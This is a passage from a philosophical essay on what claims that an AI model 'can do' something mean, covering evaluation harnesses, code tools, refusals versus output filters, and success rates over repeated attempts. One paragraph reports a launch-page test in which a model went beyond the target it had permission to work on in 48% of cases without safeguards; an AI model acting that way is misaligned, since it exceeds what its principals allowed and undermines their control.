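The weights, however, retain nothing between requests, so software has to feed any earlier reasoning back in as ordinary input. The first row is therefore right about the weights. But we usually want to know about a model in use, and for that the comparison with the chess player seems better to me.

If the harness counts as part of the system, the gap is a difference in ability. Astra with the adapter and Astra with the Standard harness are then two systems with different internal structures, and only the first can play these games well. A customer who buys a finished product has good reason to include the harness, because she can't replace it. A developer choosing a model to build on has reason to count only the weights as the system.

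ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and leaves the model to select which notes to keep. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI first published its own results for Sol, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

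This is a dispute about what Kittle calls definitional circumstances. "I can play tennis" doesn't normally mean "I can play tennis in a sandstorm", he points out, but if sandstorm tennis became a popular sport, people would ask about that ability instead. Testing a model with most of its thoughts erased is a bit like sandstorm tennis. ARC Prize may have good reasons to test models that way, and OpenAI is entitled to point out that its customers don't use them that way.

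Comparing scores without mentioning the harness can mislead readers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, including in The Next Web's own coverage, although the two figures came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, which produced Sol's figure, Astra scores 62.7%. Astra is still far better, but people who compare 99.9% with 7.8% credit the new model with an improvement that came partly from the software around it.

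The same mistake is easy to make with newer results. ARC Prize's *Results* gives a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model, including 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, all from November 2026. GPT-6's score there matches its Provider Adapter score, while GPT-5.6's is its Standard score, so the column mixes harnesses. A near-perfect score in it doesn't show how the model would do in the Standard harness.

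### Code without a tool to run it

A model that has just written a correct program has shown that it can write one, whatever tools it lacks. Running the program is a different action. A model without a tool for running code is in the same position as Mele in his office, and all five formulations agree that it has only the general ability to run the program. If the harness counts as part of the system, the system lacks the general ability too.

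The agreement depends on the model having learned to use such a tool, which involves sending the program in the right form, reading the output and correcting any errors. A model that had never learned this would need training as well as a tool. In Maier's terms, it might have a potentiality to run programs but not yet a general ability.

Astra has evidently learned it. By default, ARC Prize doesn't let models run code during its tests, but it also tested Astra in a harness with a sandbox, a closed-off space where a model can run programs. Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and one to predict the patrols. It used a fourth program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

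The sandbox let Astra run these programs, but Astra had to write them. This is good evidence that it already had the competence when it had no sandbox, just as a carpenter who picks up a saw and builds a table presumably had the ability to use a saw the day before. ARC Prize says that results from this harness reflect the combined performance of the model and its tools. That is also right, because the finished table depends on both the carpenter's skill and the saw.

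A model without a tool for running code may still be able to predict a short program's output by working through it line by line. It may also be able to solve the original problem without code, as Astra did when it played ARC-AGI-3 in the ordinary harnesses. Doing either of these doesn't show that the model can run the program.

An opportunity can also be better or worse. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robotic arms. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Robocurve then left the model unchanged but let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands per response. It succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

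Ten attempts in each condition is a small sample, but if the controls made no difference, there would be only about a 1.6% chance that all five failures occurred with the original controls. So changing the controls probably helped.

It would be hard to say whether Astra had the opportunity to stand the bottles up in the original set-up, since the arms and the bottles were there and half its attempts worked. "Ability plus opportunity" suggests a yes-or-no answer, whereas Jaster's success rates can easily describe the case. The rate is about 50% with the first set of controls held fixed and much higher with the second.

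### Refusals and filters

Suppose a released model always refuses to give users a certain class of answer, and we have independent evidence that it is competent to give such answers. We need that evidence because refusal alone doesn't show whether a model is competent: it can also refuse requests it would have failed at.

With an outside filter, we first need to specify which action it prevents. A filter on the model's output blocks the delivery of an answer the model has already written, while a filter on incoming requests keeps the question from reaching the model, so it has no chance to answer. In the table, the action is giving a user the answer, which both kinds of filter prevent.

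All five formulations then treat the filter like the locked lid of the piano. The same weights with and without the filter are duplicates, so in Vihvelin's terms they share the narrow ability and differ only in the wide one. In Whittle's terms, the model keeps the global ability, which the filter masks, but lacks the local one.

Training a model to refuse changes its weights, so the models before and after training are not duplicates, and Vihvelin's test no longer guarantees that they share their narrow abilities. Harding and Sharadin think such training mostly changes how often a model tries, but it might also damage the model's competence. We need evidence about the particular model to know whether it does.

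A model whose competence is intact but that never tries is like Lehrer's man with the red candy, and the five formulations classify it as they classified him. Vihvelin would say the model has both the general and the specific ability, Maier would say it has neither, and the other three accounts leave the question open.

Fara's account may distinguish refusals from filters, even though it allows internal masks. He counts wine as a mask, so a trained refusal could be one too. But in his example a drunk woman tries to do a handstand, whereas a refusing model doesn't try. If Fara is right that nobody has an ability she can't even try to use, and the model can't try, then it has no ability for its refusal to mask.

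The model may also decline as Jaster's vegetarian declines meat she could have eaten. The cases of Stella and Alice suggest sorting refusals by whether they respond to reasons. The sight of a policeman might have kept Stella from stealing, but no reason could persuade Alice to pick up a spider. Suppose a developer has trained a model to decline a question from the public but answer it for authorised users. Its refusal responds to a relevant difference between the users, so it seems more natural to say that it can answer the public but doesn't. If the model declined everyone, including its developer, it would be more like Alice.

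I don't think this settles the matter, because a model's refusals might depend on the wording of the developer's permission without the model understanding its purpose. But it does show that "the model refuses" covers cases that should be classified differently.

A model can also become less likely to do something without losing the ability to do it, and the two changes are easy to confuse. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. This is welcome if it holds up outside the test, but the 0% is compatible with every entry in the refusal row, and Astra may have been able to go beyond the target but not done so.

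OpenAI's phrase about safeguards helps identify which system went beyond its target. Safeguards can include filters, and a model that stays within its limits only because of a filter differs from one that would do so anyway. The two may look identical to a user of the finished product, but they behave differently when a company licenses the weights to another firm, because the trained refusals go with the weights and the filter doesn't.

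### Rare success

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

*P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ*

The chance of at least one success is about 40% in 10 attempts and about 92% in 50. So a tester who tries once will usually conclude that the model can't do the task, while one who tries 50 times and reports the best result will usually conclude that it can.

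The five analyses classify one success in twenty almost the same way as the beginner's hole-in-one, and for similar reasons. Vihvelin again denies both the general and the specific ability, because that proportion isn't suitable for most purposes.

The model's success proves that it had a simple ability, in Mele's sense, but it may prove more than the beginner's did. A program that picked its text at random would practically never produce a correct proof, so a model that produces one in 5% of attempts is doing something that greatly improves its chances. It is more like Ginger, who makes 10% of her free throws, than like someone rolling a die. We can reasonably say that it solves the problem intentionally when it succeeds, in whatever sense models do things intentionally, but it isn't reliable enough for anyone to promise a result. Mele's distinctions don't settle whether it also has a standing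 ability.

On Whittle's analysis, whether the model has the all-in local ability on the occasion depends on how we treat the random numbers that the software uses to choose among possible next tokens. If we hold them fixed along with everything else, the model will give the same correct answer every time, so it has the ability. If we let them vary, it succeeds 5% of the time in the same circumstances.

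Repeating an attempt is easier with an AI model than in golf. A beginner has to hit fifty tee shots to get fifty chances at a hole-in-one, while a company can run a model fifty times on one problem in an afternoon. Solving the problem at least once in fifty attempts is a different action from solving it on the next attempt, and by most standards a model with a 92% chance of the first has a standing ability to do it.

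A model that gives one correct answer in fifty attempts is often of limited use, because somebody still has to recognise the correct one. This is easy if a program can check the answers, as with a password or a formal proof, and the model and checker together are then a reliable system. But if the answers are fifty legal opinions, a lawyer may need longer to find the good one than to write her own.

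The arithmetic also assumes that every attempt at every problem has the same independent 5% chance of success. Suppose a second model always solves 5 of 100 problems and never solves the other 95. Its average is the same, but with fifty attempts at each problem it still solves only 5, while the first model would solve about 92. Prunty and colleagues argue that predictable failure matters more than a high average, because people can plan around failures they can foresee. By that standard, the second model may be the better choice if we can tell in advance which 5 problems it will solve, though the first is much better if we have a good checker and time for fifty attempts at each problem.

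Some published scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once, and others only if it succeeds every time. The two are easy to mix up. Willison quotes a score of 99.2% "within four attempts" for GPT-6 Astra on a test of working out what a compiled program does. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial and other analysis.

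The second score is much lower, but its standard is much harder to meet. If every task on each test were equally difficult and all attempts were independent, a model would need a success rate of only about 70% per attempt to score 99.2% within four attempts, but about 91% to score 62.5% on all five. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these rates are only illustrations. GPT-6.2 Astra may also get the same 62.5% of the questions right every time and get the rest wrong every time. Both scores describe what a model is able to do, but the first includes tasks that a user might have to run several times to get a success, while the second includes only tasks on which she could rely on the model.

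METR reports reliability more directly. It estimates the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On METR's original set of tasks, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes at a success rate of 50%, nearly eleven times the estimate of 27 minutes at 80%. Someone who says that the model "can do four-hour tasks" is using the 50% standard. Because these rates are measured across many tasks of a given length, they don't show whether retrying a failed task would help.

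METR's estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. On the revised set it introduced in January 2026, the 50% figure for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. The old figures for Opus 4.5 still illustrate the gap between two standards of reliability well, but they don't show what the strongest models can do now.

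### Rewriting "the model can do A"

People who say that a model can do A have usually left out most of what would make the claim true or false. A fuller version is:

*System S succeeds at A in a proportion r of its attempts in circumstances C, and S is (or is not) in a position to do A now.*

S might be the weights, the weights plus a harness, or a product with its filters. C includes the prompt, the tools, the range of tasks and any limit on time or tokens. The last clause determines whether the claim includes opportunity. S can be in circumstances C and still lack the opportunity to succeed, because something C doesn't specify might prevent it, as the fallen tree stopped Dina on her icy road.

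As in Harding and Sharadin's test, the success rate is the proportion of attempts that succeed, so a model that declines every request of some kind has no success rate for those requests. Reporting a rate of 0% would fail to distinguish it from a model that tries and always fails.

Here is the claim that Astra can stand bottles upright, rewritten:

*With Robocurve's modified controls and a fixed allowance of model calls, Astra's weights stood three bottles upright with robotic arms in 10 of 10 attempts. A copy without arms is not in a position to do so now.*

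The ARC-AGI-3 result is harder to fit into this form. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games at high reasoning effort, with the Provider Adapter harness and no code execution. But that score measures efficiency rather than the proportion of successes, and it comes from a single run, since ARC Prize doesn't average over several. Repeated runs might give noticeably different scores. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" and only 17.5% at "low", but with one run of each it is hard to know whether the extra reasoning lowered the score.

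For the model with the 5% chance, "it can solve these problems" could be restated as either of two claims. One is that the weights solve a problem of this kind in 5% of single attempts. The other is that the weights, together with a program that checks answers, solve about 92% of such problems when allowed fifty independent attempts at each. A user who has one attempt and no checker can rely only on the first claim.
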